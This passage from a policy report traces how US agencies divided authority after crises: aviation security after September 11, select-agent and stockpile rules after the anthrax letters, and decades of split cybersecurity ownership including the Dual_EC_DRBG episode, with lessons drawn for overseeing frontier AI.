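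In *Crisis Bureaucracy*, Cohen, Cuéllar and Weingast (2006) offer an explanation for both the reversal and the size. They argue that Bush did not want to lose a major fight in Congress, and that he also saw a chance to advance domestic policies unrelated to terrorism. Many of the agencies had older duties, such as preventing oil spills or responding to floods. If the president gave them new security work without extra money, they would have to take staff and funds from those duties. He could then shrink regulation without the political damage of attacking it openly.

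Cohen and colleagues' evidence of intent is circumstantial. The White House promised that the merger would need no new money, and it considered including the FAA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They think these choices make little sense unless weakening older duties was one of the goals, but they leave open how far Bush and his advisers consciously planned this.

Haste could explain some of the same choices. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Homeland Security Hash* describes how a small group of White House aides drew up the merger, assuming that including more agencies would make a better reorganization. When one of them needed a research laboratory, he phoned a friend, who suggested Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory, with no further discussion. People carefully planning to undermine regulation would probably have put more thought into which agencies they chose.

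The evidence that older duties suffered is stronger, and most of it concerns the Coast Guard. *Running Aground* (Cuéllar 2007) reports that the hours its boats and aircraft spent on marine safety fell by 43 percent, and the hours they spent on environmental protection fell by 64 percent. Its yearly spending on environmental protection dropped from over $250 million in 2001 to less than $150 million in 2005. Congress had expected something like this and wrote protections for the older duties into the law, but the department's head could still shift resources.

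Supporters of the merger can argue that the attacks caused the change. Port security rose from less than 2 percent of Coast Guard operations to 56 percent by the first week of October 2001, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Where to Place the U.S. Coast Guard for Success*. The Coast Guard didn't change departments until 17 months later, and the fall in hours that Cuéllar reports also came almost entirely before the move. He replies that the new department made an emergency shift permanent. The Coast Guard later reported that it was meeting some of its older goals, but Cuéllar objects that it measured compliance with fishing rules only on the boats it chose to board. It is hard to say how much the merger added, because nobody can observe a Coast Guard that stayed in the Transportation Department.

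Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in August 2005, tested the department's disaster work. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), independent until the merger, was slow to help people stranded in the city. That fits both *Crisis Bureaucracy* and Birkland's finding that the focus on terrorism drew attention away from natural disasters. But FEMA had also responded slowly to Hurricane Andrew in 1992, when it was still independent. And the Coast Guard, by then in the same department, rescued nearly half of the 75,000 people stranded in New Orleans, according to a newspaper account that Cuéllar cites. Search and rescue was the one older duty that the Coast Guard chose not to cut after September 11.

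So joining the department did not damage every older duty. Rescue crews are hard to cut because people notice at once when nobody comes, but fewer pollution inspections may go unnoticed for years. FEMA's response to Katrina is poor evidence about intent, since a badly designed merger could have weakened the agency as easily as a cynical one. In 2006 Congress strengthened FEMA inside the department rather than making it independent again.

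### Applying the six factors

Blame explains this case well, since the FAA lost the part of its work that had failed and kept the rest. But not every agency that was open to blame lost work. In July 2001 an FBI agent wrote a memo suggesting a closer look at flight schools, and the memo did not reach the FAA until well after the attacks, yet the FBI kept its counterterrorism role.

The FAA lost responsibility for aviation security even though it had legal power and was the first agency to act. On September 11 it ordered every civilian aircraft over the country to land, and in the following weeks it imposed new security requirements. This outcome contradicts the prediction that the first agency to act keeps a leading role.

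The way the harm was described shaped the debate but did not decide which department got the job. The Senate voted 100–0 for a bill that treated hijacking as a crime, but the Justice Department did not get the screeners. Sixteen months later, TSA left the Transportation Department because "homeland security" had become a category of its own. In 2001, President Bush got the screeners placed where he wanted but did not get to use contractors, and he supported the new homeland security department only after opposing it for months. Both changes required a statute, so they are weak evidence of what a president could do alone.

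The committees' behavior was more complicated than the prediction. A House committee voted to keep the Coast Guard out of the department, and lost. But Congress left oversight of the merged agencies divided among many committees, so members could accept an agency's transfer and still keep their oversight of the agency. O'Hara, Murphy and colleagues (2015), in *Turf Wars*, argue that this arrangement makes the country less safe and takes up too much of department leaders' time.

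Aviation security is least like frontier AI in its staffing. TSA went from no screeners to more than 60,000 in about a year. It could hire that fast because the law required little more than citizenship, a high school diploma or equivalent experience, a background check and some tests. Congress could create an AI agency just as quickly, but it could not staff it the same way, because few people can test a frontier model.

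## Who took charge of dangerous pathogens after the anthrax letters?

About a week after the September 11 hijackings, someone mailed the first of at least four letters containing anthrax spores to news organizations and members of Congress. By November 20, 2001, 22 people had developed anthrax, 11 of them by inhaling the spores. Five of those 11 died, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011). Congress had responded to the hijackings by giving aviation security to one new agency. After the letters, it divided authority over dangerous pathogens among four departments, and part of that arrangement lasted less than a year and a half.

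### Who sent the letters?

Public health officials opened the investigation, and the FBI took over once the anthrax cases looked deliberate. For years the FBI focused on Steven Hatfill, a former Army laboratory scientist. The government later cleared him and paid him a settlement. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher at the Army's infectious disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, saying that Ivins had acted alone.

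No court ever tested that conclusion. In its summary, quoted in the Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010), the department said that by 2007 investigators had "conclusively" traced the anthrax to a single batch of spores that Ivins created and maintained. In 2011, a National Research Council committee that reviewed the science agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain, a type of anthrax used in laboratories. But it found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). The FBI replied that it had never relied on science alone. The committee took no position on Ivins's guilt.

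Congress passed its two main laws on pathogens within nine months of the first letter, when the government did not know who had sent it. Those laws mostly try to keep dangerous people away from pathogens, but if the FBI was right, the sender already worked with anthrax for the government.

### How Congress divided the work

A small federal program already existed before the letters were sent. In 1996 Congress had told the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to list dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as "select agents," and to regulate their transfer. HHS gave the job to its Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), as *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* explains. But a laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped it did not have to register, so the government had no complete list of places to check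 when the FBI went looking for the source of the spores.

The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 barred certain people from handling select agents, including convicted felons and citizens of countries the United States considers sponsors of terrorism. The Bioterrorism Act of June 2002 then required every laboratory that possessed a listed agent to register. HHS remained responsible for the list of agents that threaten people, and the Agriculture Department was given its own list of agents that threaten animals and plants. The Justice Department became responsible for background checks, which the FBI carries out.

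Homeland Security took on newer tasks when it opened in 2003. It judged which biological threats were serious and ran BioWatch, a network of air samplers meant to detect an attack on a city. It also acquired the Plum Island Animal Disease Center, off Long Island, where Agriculture Department scientists studied foot-and-mouth disease. The scientists kept working there after the transfer. Homeland Security later built a replacement in Kansas, but agreed in 2019 that the Agriculture Department would own and run it.

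### How the select agent rules work

A laboratory applies to register with the CDC or the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service. It names an official responsible for compliance, submits safety and security plans, and lists everyone who will have access. The FBI checks each of those people against criminal, immigration and terrorism databases. Once registered, the laboratory must keep inventories, get approval before sending an agent elsewhere, and report any theft, loss or release. Regulators inspect the laboratory and can suspend its registration.

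Researchers also need advance approval for some experiments, such as making a listed pathogen resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, reinforces the rules through its grants. Its infectious disease institute, NIAID, forbids recipients who have been refused registration from spending grant money on select agents. The Pentagon and other agencies added stricter rules for their own laboratories, according to *The Impact of Regulations, Safety Considerations and Physical Limitations on Research Progress*.

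The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* found that no other federal law on laboratory safety and security has enforceable penalties. But the program covers only what is on its list. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* points out that, for manufactured genetic material, the rules cover complete genomes but not shorter dangerous sequences.

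### Why the medical stockpile came back

In 1999 Congress told HHS and the CDC to build a National Pharmaceutical Stockpile for terrorist attacks and large disasters. *Who You Gonna Call?* (Prior, 2004) describes identical packages of drugs and equipment, each enough to fill a wide-body aircraft, that the CDC promised to deliver within 12 hours. On September 11, 2001, one reached New York within seven hours of the health secretary's order. In October the CDC sent antibiotics to Florida, where doctors had confirmed that two men had been exposed to anthrax.

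Although the CDC had handled both emergencies well, the Homeland Security Act gave the new Department of Homeland Security responsibility for the national medical stockpile's goals, funding and deployment. In March 2003 the stockpile became the Strategic National Stockpile, under joint management. Homeland Security was legally in charge, but the CDC still evaluated requests and sent the supplies.

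Two months later, a national exercise simulated attacks on Chicago and Seattle. Officials in the two departments did not know how to handle a state's urgent request for medical supplies. They insisted that the request come from the governor, who had already declared an emergency and formally asked for help.

That July, the new House Select Committee on Homeland Security, which oversaw the department, tried to keep the stockpile there. Its *Project BioShield Act of 2003* (2003) would have had the Homeland Security Secretary maintain the stockpile in coordination with HHS. The administration instead proposed a budget that returned the stockpile and its money to HHS. The final Project BioShield Act, which President Bush signed on July 21, 2004, made that transfer law. Homeland Security could still require HHS to deploy the stockpile, and it kept the job of identifying threats. According to ASPR,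 the HHS preparedness office, Homeland Security still identifies the threats and HHS buys the drugs.

The transfer was most likely reversed so quickly because it had moved legal control and money but not the work. The CDC's staff had never left, so returning the stockpile was easy. Choosing drugs and advising doctors remained medical jobs, and Prior reports that the health secretary believed he still had considerable legal authority to deploy the stockpile. The exercise alone is weak evidence that the arrangement had failed, since any new system might struggle after two months, and an interim national plan clarified some of the roles that September.

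### More money, fewer papers per dollar

The stockpile's budget rose from $52 million in 2001 to $645 million in 2002, then fell to $300 million in 2003. In its 2004 budget, Congress set aside another $5.6 billion for Project BioShield to buy medicines and vaccines over ten years. Later Congresses canceled or moved more than a third of that money, though some of what they moved still paid for similar work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*.

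Research money grew too, but scientists worried that the new rules would drive people out of the field. Dias, Casman and colleagues tested this in a 2010 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted papers on the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, examined co-authorship, and compared output with research funding before and after 2002. They found more papers and more new authors after 2002, but each paper cost much more. According to Grant's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, anthrax researchers published 17 papers per $1 million before 2002 and only 3 afterwards. The cost of an Ebola paper roughly doubled.

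It is hard to say how much of that the rules caused. Funding jumped at the same time, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money usually spends some of it on buildings, equipment and training before any papers appear. Some of the money may have gone to vaccines or tests, which a count of papers largely misses. Seventeen papers for $1 million is also suspiciously cheap, so other funds probably paid for some of the earlier research. The two pathogens studied may not represent the whole list.

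Interviews make it more believable that the rules caused part of the increase. Researchers told Casman that paperwork had doubled the time some projects took, and that research money was going to guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the Army's Fort Detrick laboratory, told Grant that clearance to enter its most secure area took about a month in 1998. By 2010, new staff waited six to nine months to enter a less secure laboratory, where they trained for the top one. Hensley had also spent nine months trying to get a sample from Germany of a virus that had killed an American soldier. The Army's own rules went beyond the federal ones. She still accepted the regulations "as the price of doing business."

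### Did the rules guard against the right danger?

*Pathogen Security-Help or Hindrance?* recounts Casadevall and Relman's argument that the rules might hinder research on treatments and so leave the country more vulnerable to an attack. Some of the record keeping also seems badly suited to living things. Casman found that researchers had to record the precise volume of a sample even when they moved it between containers in the same laboratory. But bacteria multiply, so a thief could take a few cells, leaving the volume almost unchanged, and grow more elsewhere.

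Ivins went on working with anthrax for several years after background checks began in 2003. The checks screened for past crimes and terrorist links, so they couldn't reliably identify a trusted employee who is a threat but has neither.

Accidents are a separate danger. In 2014 a CDC laboratory sent other CDC staff anthrax samples it believed were dead, and dozens of people may have been exposed. A year later the Pentagon disclosed that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had spent about a decade shipping live anthrax to laboratories that expected dead spores. Both sites were registered and employed people who had passed the checks.

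The program does address accidents, since laboratories need a safety plan and must report releases. In 2007 the CDC suspended Texas A&M University's select agent research after the university failed to report that a worker had caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease. A watchdog group, the Sunshine Project, rather than the regulators, had discovered the infection through public records requests.

Registration is the strongest part of the case for the rules. Regulators now know which laboratories hold anthrax and who has access to it, and they can shut down a laboratory that breaks the rules. Nobody can show how many attacks registration has prevented, because such attacks were already rare. But a register would have helped the FBI in 2001 even if it had not stopped the sender, and it costs little compared with logging every movement of a sample.

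### Risky experiments

A registered laboratory with reliable staff can still run an experiment that shouldn't be done. The main argument has been over gain-of-function research, which changes a pathogen in ways that may make it more contagious or harmful, often to learn how it might evolve naturally. The government has mostly controlled this research by attaching conditions to its funding. It paused some influenza, SARS and MERS experiments in 2014, adopted a framework in 2017 that let HHS fund them again after a review, and issued a broader policy in 2024 (Reason, 2025). Critics said that none of these stopped the most dangerous work.

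In May 2025 President Trump ordered a stricter approach, which led to the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20. The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, defined as research that could seriously harm society through any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. A single review body is to examine borderline proposals, normally within 90 days. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the main change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the possible consequences of an experiment.

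That closes a gap but gives researchers less certainty. Some supporters of tighter rules feared the vague wording would cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). ASM, the microbiologists' society, objected more strongly. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, argued in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps detect, prevent and treat illness. Under NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, research already flagged as potentially dangerous stayed on hold until the agency could write its own requirements.

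The policy does not change the select agent rules, and it gives the White House final say over every agency's plan for carrying it out. Because it relies on federal funding, it only encourages institutions without that funding to follow similar procedures. Stopping all such research would take a new statute, according to a footnote. Purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents, is mostly exempt, though a White House group is to monitor the overlap between biology and AI. Funding conditions would be an even weaker tool for frontier AI, because companies pay for most of that work themselves.

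Accident reporting may change too. NIH's current biosafety guidelines cover research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending them to all biohazards. According to a comparison by NIH (2026), institutions would have to report any possible laboratory infection and every incident in the two highest-security types of laboratory. The proposal covers only institutions NIH supports.

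### Why staff mattered more than blame

Of the six factors, staff explains the most here. Homeland Security gained formal control of the stockpile but still needed the CDC to run it, and control later returned to HHS. Existing legal power also mattered, because HHS already regulated transfers of select agents and Congress built on that program.

Blame came too late to have much effect on which agencies took charge. The government did not publicly name Ivins as the sender until 2008, years after the new arrangements were made, and the Army kept the laboratory where he had worked. Officials' treatment of the letters as terrorism explains only part of the result. It helped the FBI and Homeland Security gain work, but Congress left laboratory regulation to the health and agriculture departments.

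President Bush supported both moving the stockpile and returning it, so the case can't show whether he would have prevailed against a department that disagreed. It also provides only limited evidence about the influence of congressional committees. The House committee that wanted Homeland Security to keep the stockpile lost, but it was new and temporary, and older committees already oversaw HHS.

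The stockpile shows the risk of transferring responsibility for frontier AI by changing only the law and the budget. If the Pentagon took over model testing but CAISI's specialists stayed at Commerce, the Pentagon would have to ask them for help in the next emergency, and a company or governor might not know which department to call.

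## Why has cybersecurity never had a single owner?

Congress divided authority over dangerous pathogens within nine months of the first anthrax letter, but authority over cybersecurity has been split for four decades without anyone planning it. NSA protects military and intelligence networks, CISA helps defend civilian ones, NIST writes standards, the FBI investigates crimes, and regulators such as TSA make rules for their own industries. After major attacks, the government has mostly added agencies to this list without removing any.

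### NSA against the Commerce Department

In 1983 President Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. He asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?", and the answer was yes, according to Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*, quoted in Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016).

The White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (September 1984), a directive better known as NSDD-145, made NSA's director the "national manager" for the security of government computers, with power to approve all standards in the field. The Commerce Department's National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, could issue computer security standards only if a steering group under the national security adviser approved them. The directive also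 covered "sensitive, but unclassified" information whose loss could harm national security, so NSA's authority reached into civilian departments. NSA still needed a department head's consent to examine that department's facilities, and it could only advise private companies.

The film was probably not the main reason NSA got this role. In an internal memo, an assistant to NSA's director wrote that the agency had "engineered" the directive and removed the Bureau of Standards from the work, according to EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987*. EPIC, a privacy group, obtained the memo through a public records request. If the memo is right, NSA already wanted the role, and Reagan's question gave it the chance to take it.

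NSA had a reasonable case. GAO surveyed 25 computer systems in 17 civilian agencies and found every system vulnerable. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called the directive a positive step. Even the deputy director of the Bureau of Standards, Raymond Kammer, told Congress that NSA had technical skills his bureau lacked and was unlikely to acquire.

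Members of Congress objected mainly to military control of civilian information. Representative Jack Brooks complained that "NSA has a propensity and a tendency to classify everything," according to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Computer Security Act of 1987* (1987). Brooks had written the 1965 law behind Commerce's role in computer standards, so he was also defending his own work. Representative Dan Glickman objected that the White House had avoided public notice and congressional oversight by issuing what was really a regulation as a security directive.

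In October 1986 the national security adviser, John Poindexter, made the dispute worse by defining sensitive information to include economic, financial, industrial and agricultural data. Kammer said the definition covered any data that anyone would spend money on. Companies that sold access to news and legal databases feared that NSA would restrict material that was already public. Bankers objected to NSA's plan to stop certifying the encryption standard that protected their money transfers.

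Poindexter's successor withdrew the policy in March 1987 after negotiating with the committees handling Glickman's bill. That bill became the Computer Security Act, which Reagan signed in January 1988. The act made the Bureau of Standards responsible for protecting sensitive but unclassified information in federal computers, but gave it no control over classified systems or certain military and intelligence systems. NSA's leaders had argued that two programs would duplicate each other's work.

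NSA kept much of its influence as an adviser. The law required the bureau to draw on NSA's technical guidelines where the bureau judged them suitable, and reserved a seat for NSA on a new advisory board. Agencies had to send their security plans to both organizations. In 1989 the directors of NIST and NSA signed an agreement that created a working group with three members from each agency. The IT Law Wiki notes that critics thought the agreement gave NSA more authority than Congress had intended. The next year a narrower White House directive replaced NSDD-145 and limited NSA's role as national manager to national security systems.

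### Who controlled encryption?

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s, companies wanted encryption that customers would trust, while the NSA and the FBI wanted to keep reading the messages of foreign targets and criminal suspects.

In April 1993, the Clinton administration proposed a compromise, the Clipper chip. NSA designed it for secure telephones and kept its encryption method secret. Each chip had its own key, which the government would split between NIST and the Treasury. Investigators with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves and listen to the call.

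NIST adopted the system as a voluntary federal standard in February 1994, although almost all the public comments opposed it. A few months later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around it. Each call carried a block of data that identified the chip to investigators, but the checksum that verified the block was only 16 bits long. A modified device could try about 65,000 possibilities to find a false block that another Clipper phone would accept but that would be useless for a wiretap. Few customers outside government bought the phones, and the administration gave up on the plan. The Computer Security Act had given NIST the final say over such standards, but NIST had adopted one that NSA designed.

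The fight over encryption exports had a different result. The State Department, with advice from the NSA, licensed encryption as a weapon of war. It generally allowed mass-market software abroad only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, short enough for an attacker to try every possible key. In November 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's export controls.

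Commerce did not loosen the rules much at first. Companies could export somewhat stronger encryption products, but only if they promised to build in a way for the government to recover the keys. The Pentagon still had a say in licensing, and the Justice Department now did too. Commerce removed most limits on retail products in January 2000, after years of lobbying by software companies, pressure from Congress and lawsuits arguing that computer code was protected speech. Moving encryption to a department that also promoted exports may have made that easier, but the move alone did not change the policy. Commerce's export bureau, since renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security, acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

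### The standard that NIST withdrew

Encryption keys are safe only if nobody can predict them, so computers need good random numbers to make them. In 2006 NIST published a standard with four ways to generate such numbers. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and was much slower than the others.

The generator relied on two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on such a curve by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is practically impossible. The generator kept a secret number, *s*, and used *s*Q to produce its output and *s*P to produce its next secret.

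In 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, two Microsoft researchers, pointed out that whoever chose the points P and Q could have picked them so as to know a number *e* for which P = *e*Q. One block of output revealed almost all of *s*Q, and the few missing bits were easy to guess. Multiplying *s*Q by *e* gives *s*P, which determines the next secret. Anyone who knew *e* could then predict everything the generator produced afterward, including encryption keys.

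Shumow and Ferguson did not accuse NSA of knowing *e*, and NIST kept the method in its standard. In September 2013, newspapers reported that NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. *The New York Times* connected this to the 2006 standard. In December, Reuters reported that NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. NSA has never confirmed that it had a secret way in, although its director of research later called the agency's continued support for the method after 2007 regrettable.

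Other people could exploit the same design. Juniper Networks used Dual_EC_DRBG in its firewalls with its own choice of Q. In 2015 the company disclosed that someone had tampered with its code, and researchers found that the intruder had replaced Juniper's Q with another point. That could have let the intruder decrypt customers' traffic.

Within days of the 2013 reports, NIST advised against using the method, and it removed the method from the standard over the next two years. In 2014 an outside panel urged NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge NSA's advice for itself. In a 2016 policy, NIST promised to be more open about how it develops cryptographic standards, including NSA's part, but it still consults the agency. That year NIST also opened a public contest to choose encryption that could resist quantum computers. Researchers around the world spent years trying to break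 the entries before NIST issued the first resulting standards in 2024.

### What later attacks changed

In 2008 spyware from an infected flash drive spread through the Pentagon's networks, including classified ones, and took about 14 months to clear. Defense Secretary Robert Gates responded in June 2009 by ordering the creation of Cyber Command. It started work in 2010 at NSA's headquarters, under NSA's director, and relied heavily on NSA's people and equipment. Gates needed no new statute because he was reorganizing his own department. Cyber Command defends military networks and can attack foreign ones, but it did not take over the protection of civilian companies. President Obama argued in 2016 that one officer should no longer lead both NSA and Cyber Command.

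CISA's creation in November 2018 did not follow a particular attack. The law turned an existing Homeland Security office, the National Protection and Programs Directorate, into an agency with a clearer name and more standing in the department. Congress had already given the department power in 2014 to issue binding security orders to civilian agencies, and the 2018 law added almost no power over private companies.

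Two years later, the security company FireEye discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to network software made by SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers received the updates. The hackers, whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence officers, used the code to break into federal agencies and companies. Neither NSA nor CISA had noticed. On the day the breach became public, December 13, 2020, CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect the software.

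A commission recommended creating the office of the National Cyber Director in March 2020, and both houses of Congress had passed the bill to do so before the SolarWinds breach became public. Because the bill became law after that, on January 1, 2021, a historian could easily mistake SolarWinds for the cause of the reform.

In May 2021 criminals locked Colonial Pipeline's business computers and demanded a ransom. The company shut a pipeline that carried about 45 percent of the East Coast's fuel, and drivers emptied filling stations. Colonial went to the FBI. Four days after the attack, the acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) told senators that the company had not contacted his agency directly. Even if it had, CISA had no power to order pipeline companies to do anything.

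TSA had authority over pipeline security because the law passed after September 11 made it responsible for security in all forms of transportation, including pipelines. For two decades it relied on voluntary guidelines, and GAO found that its pipeline security branch had only one employee in 2014. Within three weeks of the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack, TSA required major operators to report cyber incidents to CISA within 12 hours. A second directive in July required specific protections. TSA used its emergency power to issue both directives without public comment.

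TSA's legal power proved more useful than its expertise. Operators complained that some of its detailed instructions suited office computers and could disrupt the equipment that runs a pipeline. In 2022 TSA rewrote the second directive to set security goals and let companies propose how to meet them. An agency that used an old power against a frontier AI company after an incident might also issue instructions that don't suit the technology, and it might not have a year to correct them.

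### Should the government use a flaw or get it fixed?

NSA spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, and the same software often runs on both. If NSA finds a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, it can use the flaw for espionage or tell the maker. Telling the maker protects everyone who installs the fix, including the people NSA wants to spy on, but keeping quiet leaves Americans exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw.

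The U.S. government had a process for making this choice by 2010, but it kept the policy secret until a lawsuit forced it to release a partly censored copy of *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process* (2015). "Equities" means the agencies' competing interests. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA hacking tools. In May 2017, the WannaCry attack used one of them to spread around the world, disrupting about a third of England's hospital trusts. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, reportedly after a warning from NSA, but many organizations had not installed it.

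That November the White House published a new charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017). An agency that learns of a new flaw submits it to a central office, and a board from the intelligence agencies and other departments, including Commerce and Homeland Security, decides what to do. The board considers how widely people use the software, how likely an enemy is to find the flaw, whether a fix is practical and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. The charter favors disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. Each year the board is supposed to reconsider the flaws it has kept secret.

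The process has two weaknesses. The NSA, which has a strong interest in keeping flaws secret, runs the central office, as Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* points out. Agencies can also withhold a flaw if they bought it under a contract that forbids disclosure. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, according to a government report to Congress, but the number they kept secret is classified, so outsiders can't tell how often the preference for disclosure prevails.

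If frontier models found software flaws by the thousands, a board that meets to debate each flaw couldn't review them all. The rule for handling flaws the board doesn't review would then matter more than the board's judgment.

### CISA in 2026

By November 2026 CISA had lost more than 1,000 people, a third of its workforce, according to *Palantir exec nominated to lead CISA; lame-duck Senate vote is uncertain* (Matishak and Smalley, 2026). Republicans had complained for years that CISA's work against online disinformation during elections singled out conservatives. The cuts therefore had little to do with how well CISA protected computers. NSA avoided cuts on that scale but lost senior leaders in a political purge in 2025, according to *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (Brennan Center, 2026).

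The administration's plans for CISA conflict. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, wanted to hire 300 people to fill gaps, while the president's 2027 budget proposed eliminating nearly 900 more positions and cutting over $700 million (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). About 250 prospective employees were waiting for security clearances in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

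CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Trump returned to office. In November he nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief of the data company Palantir. *Trump’s CISA director pick ducks questions about budget, staffing, priorities* (Geller, 2026) reports that LoSapio gave few details at his hearing about how he would rebuild the agency. A Democratic and a Republican senator planned to hold up the nomination after his remarks about the January 6 attack on the Capitol. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027.

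CISA also still lacks the reporting power that Congress promised it after SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline. A 2022 law requires CISA to write a rule making companies that run critical infrastructure report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline. It sent the final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, and the rule was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, most companies can choose whether to tell CISA about an attack.

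Part of the delay comes from divided ownership. Many companies asked CISA to fit its rule to the reporting rules they already follow. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes how a cyberattack on one utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition of an incident. Even the finished rule would cover frontier AI companies only if they fell within its definition of critical infrastructure. It also deals with cyber incidents, so a model that misbehaved without breaching anyone's computers might not count.

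### Why no agency won

TSA has a role in pipelines because it had the legal power to act. Legal power also explains why CISA could act quickly to protect federal agencies from SolarWinds but could do little for Colonial. NSA lost the 1987 fight in Congress but kept its influence through its staff, because NIST still needed its cryptographers. The way officials described each problem also mattered, because "cybersecurity" covers so many kinds of harm that no single description ever fit them all. A breach of military networks led to a military command, and a fuel shortage led to rules from a transportation agency.

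Blame for a failure does little to predict whether an agency will lose its cybersecurity work to another. NSA kept its work after Dual_EC_DRBG and the Shadow Brokers leak. TSA kept pipeline security despite having neglected it, and began to use the power it already had. CISA did suffer badly, but because of its election work, and no rival took over the work it lost.

Reagan tried to put NSA in charge of civilian standards and failed, which shows the limits of a president's order when Congress is willing to legislate. The committee prediction fits this 1980s case well, since the committees with authority over Commerce's standards work forced the White House to back down. Trump weakened CISA in an easier way, by cutting its staff by a third while leaving its statute and formal jurisdiction in place.

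### Is divided ownership a failure or a safeguard?

Companies under attack have reason to call divided ownership a failure. They may not know whom to call, and the agency they reach may lack the power to help. Division can also leave work undone, as it did on pipeline security when TSA had the authority but CISA had most of the government's civilian cyber expertise. A single agency might have fixed some of this, but nothing suggests it would have caught the SolarWinds breach, which NSA missed despite having far more money than CISA.

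Dual_EC_DRBG is the best test of the case for dividing ownership, and the result is mixed. NIST published its standards, so researchers outside government could find the problem, and when trust collapsed NIST could withdraw the method without NSA's permission. An intelligence agency that owned the standard would have had more reason to defend it. But the safeguard failed for seven years. NIST did not reject NSA's method in 2006 or 2007, although it had the legal independence to do so.

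Britain chose a more unified arrangement. Since 2016 its National Cyber Security Centre has given companies and the public one place to go for help. The centre is part of GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, which makes it easier to share secret knowledge about attackers. It also means that the people who want to exploit a flaw work under the same director as the people who want to fix it. In 2018 GCHQ published its process for deciding whether to exploit a flaw or have it fixed, but outsiders have the same trouble checking its decisions as Americans have checking those of their own government.

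An independent civilian tester of frontier AI would be worth having alongside NSA only if it could afford its own experts and had direct access to the models. Otherwise it would depend on NSA's account of what a model can do, much as NIST depended on NSA's advice about random number generation.

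## What happened when one agency was given a whole technology?

Several agencies have always shared responsibility for cybersecurity, but Congress has twice put a technology under a single agency. In 1946 it placed almost all atomic energy work under one new commission, and in 1998 it voted to give the State Department sole charge of licensing commercial satellite exports. Congress eventually broke up the commission, and it later let licensing for most satellites return to the Commerce Department.

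### The Army loses the bomb

The Army built the first atomic bombs through the Manhattan Project, so in 1945 it controlled the laboratories, the factories and most of the experts. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the War Department drafted a bill to govern atomic energy in peacetime. Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it that October. The May-Johnson bill would have given a part-time commission sweeping powers over atomic research and allowed military officers to hold the commission's top posts.

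General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, testified that only government control could prevent misuse of atomic power. Many of the project's scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge objected. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that they had put up with military control of research during the war but found it unacceptable in peacetime. President Truman, who had urged Congress to pass the bill quickly, withdrew his support.

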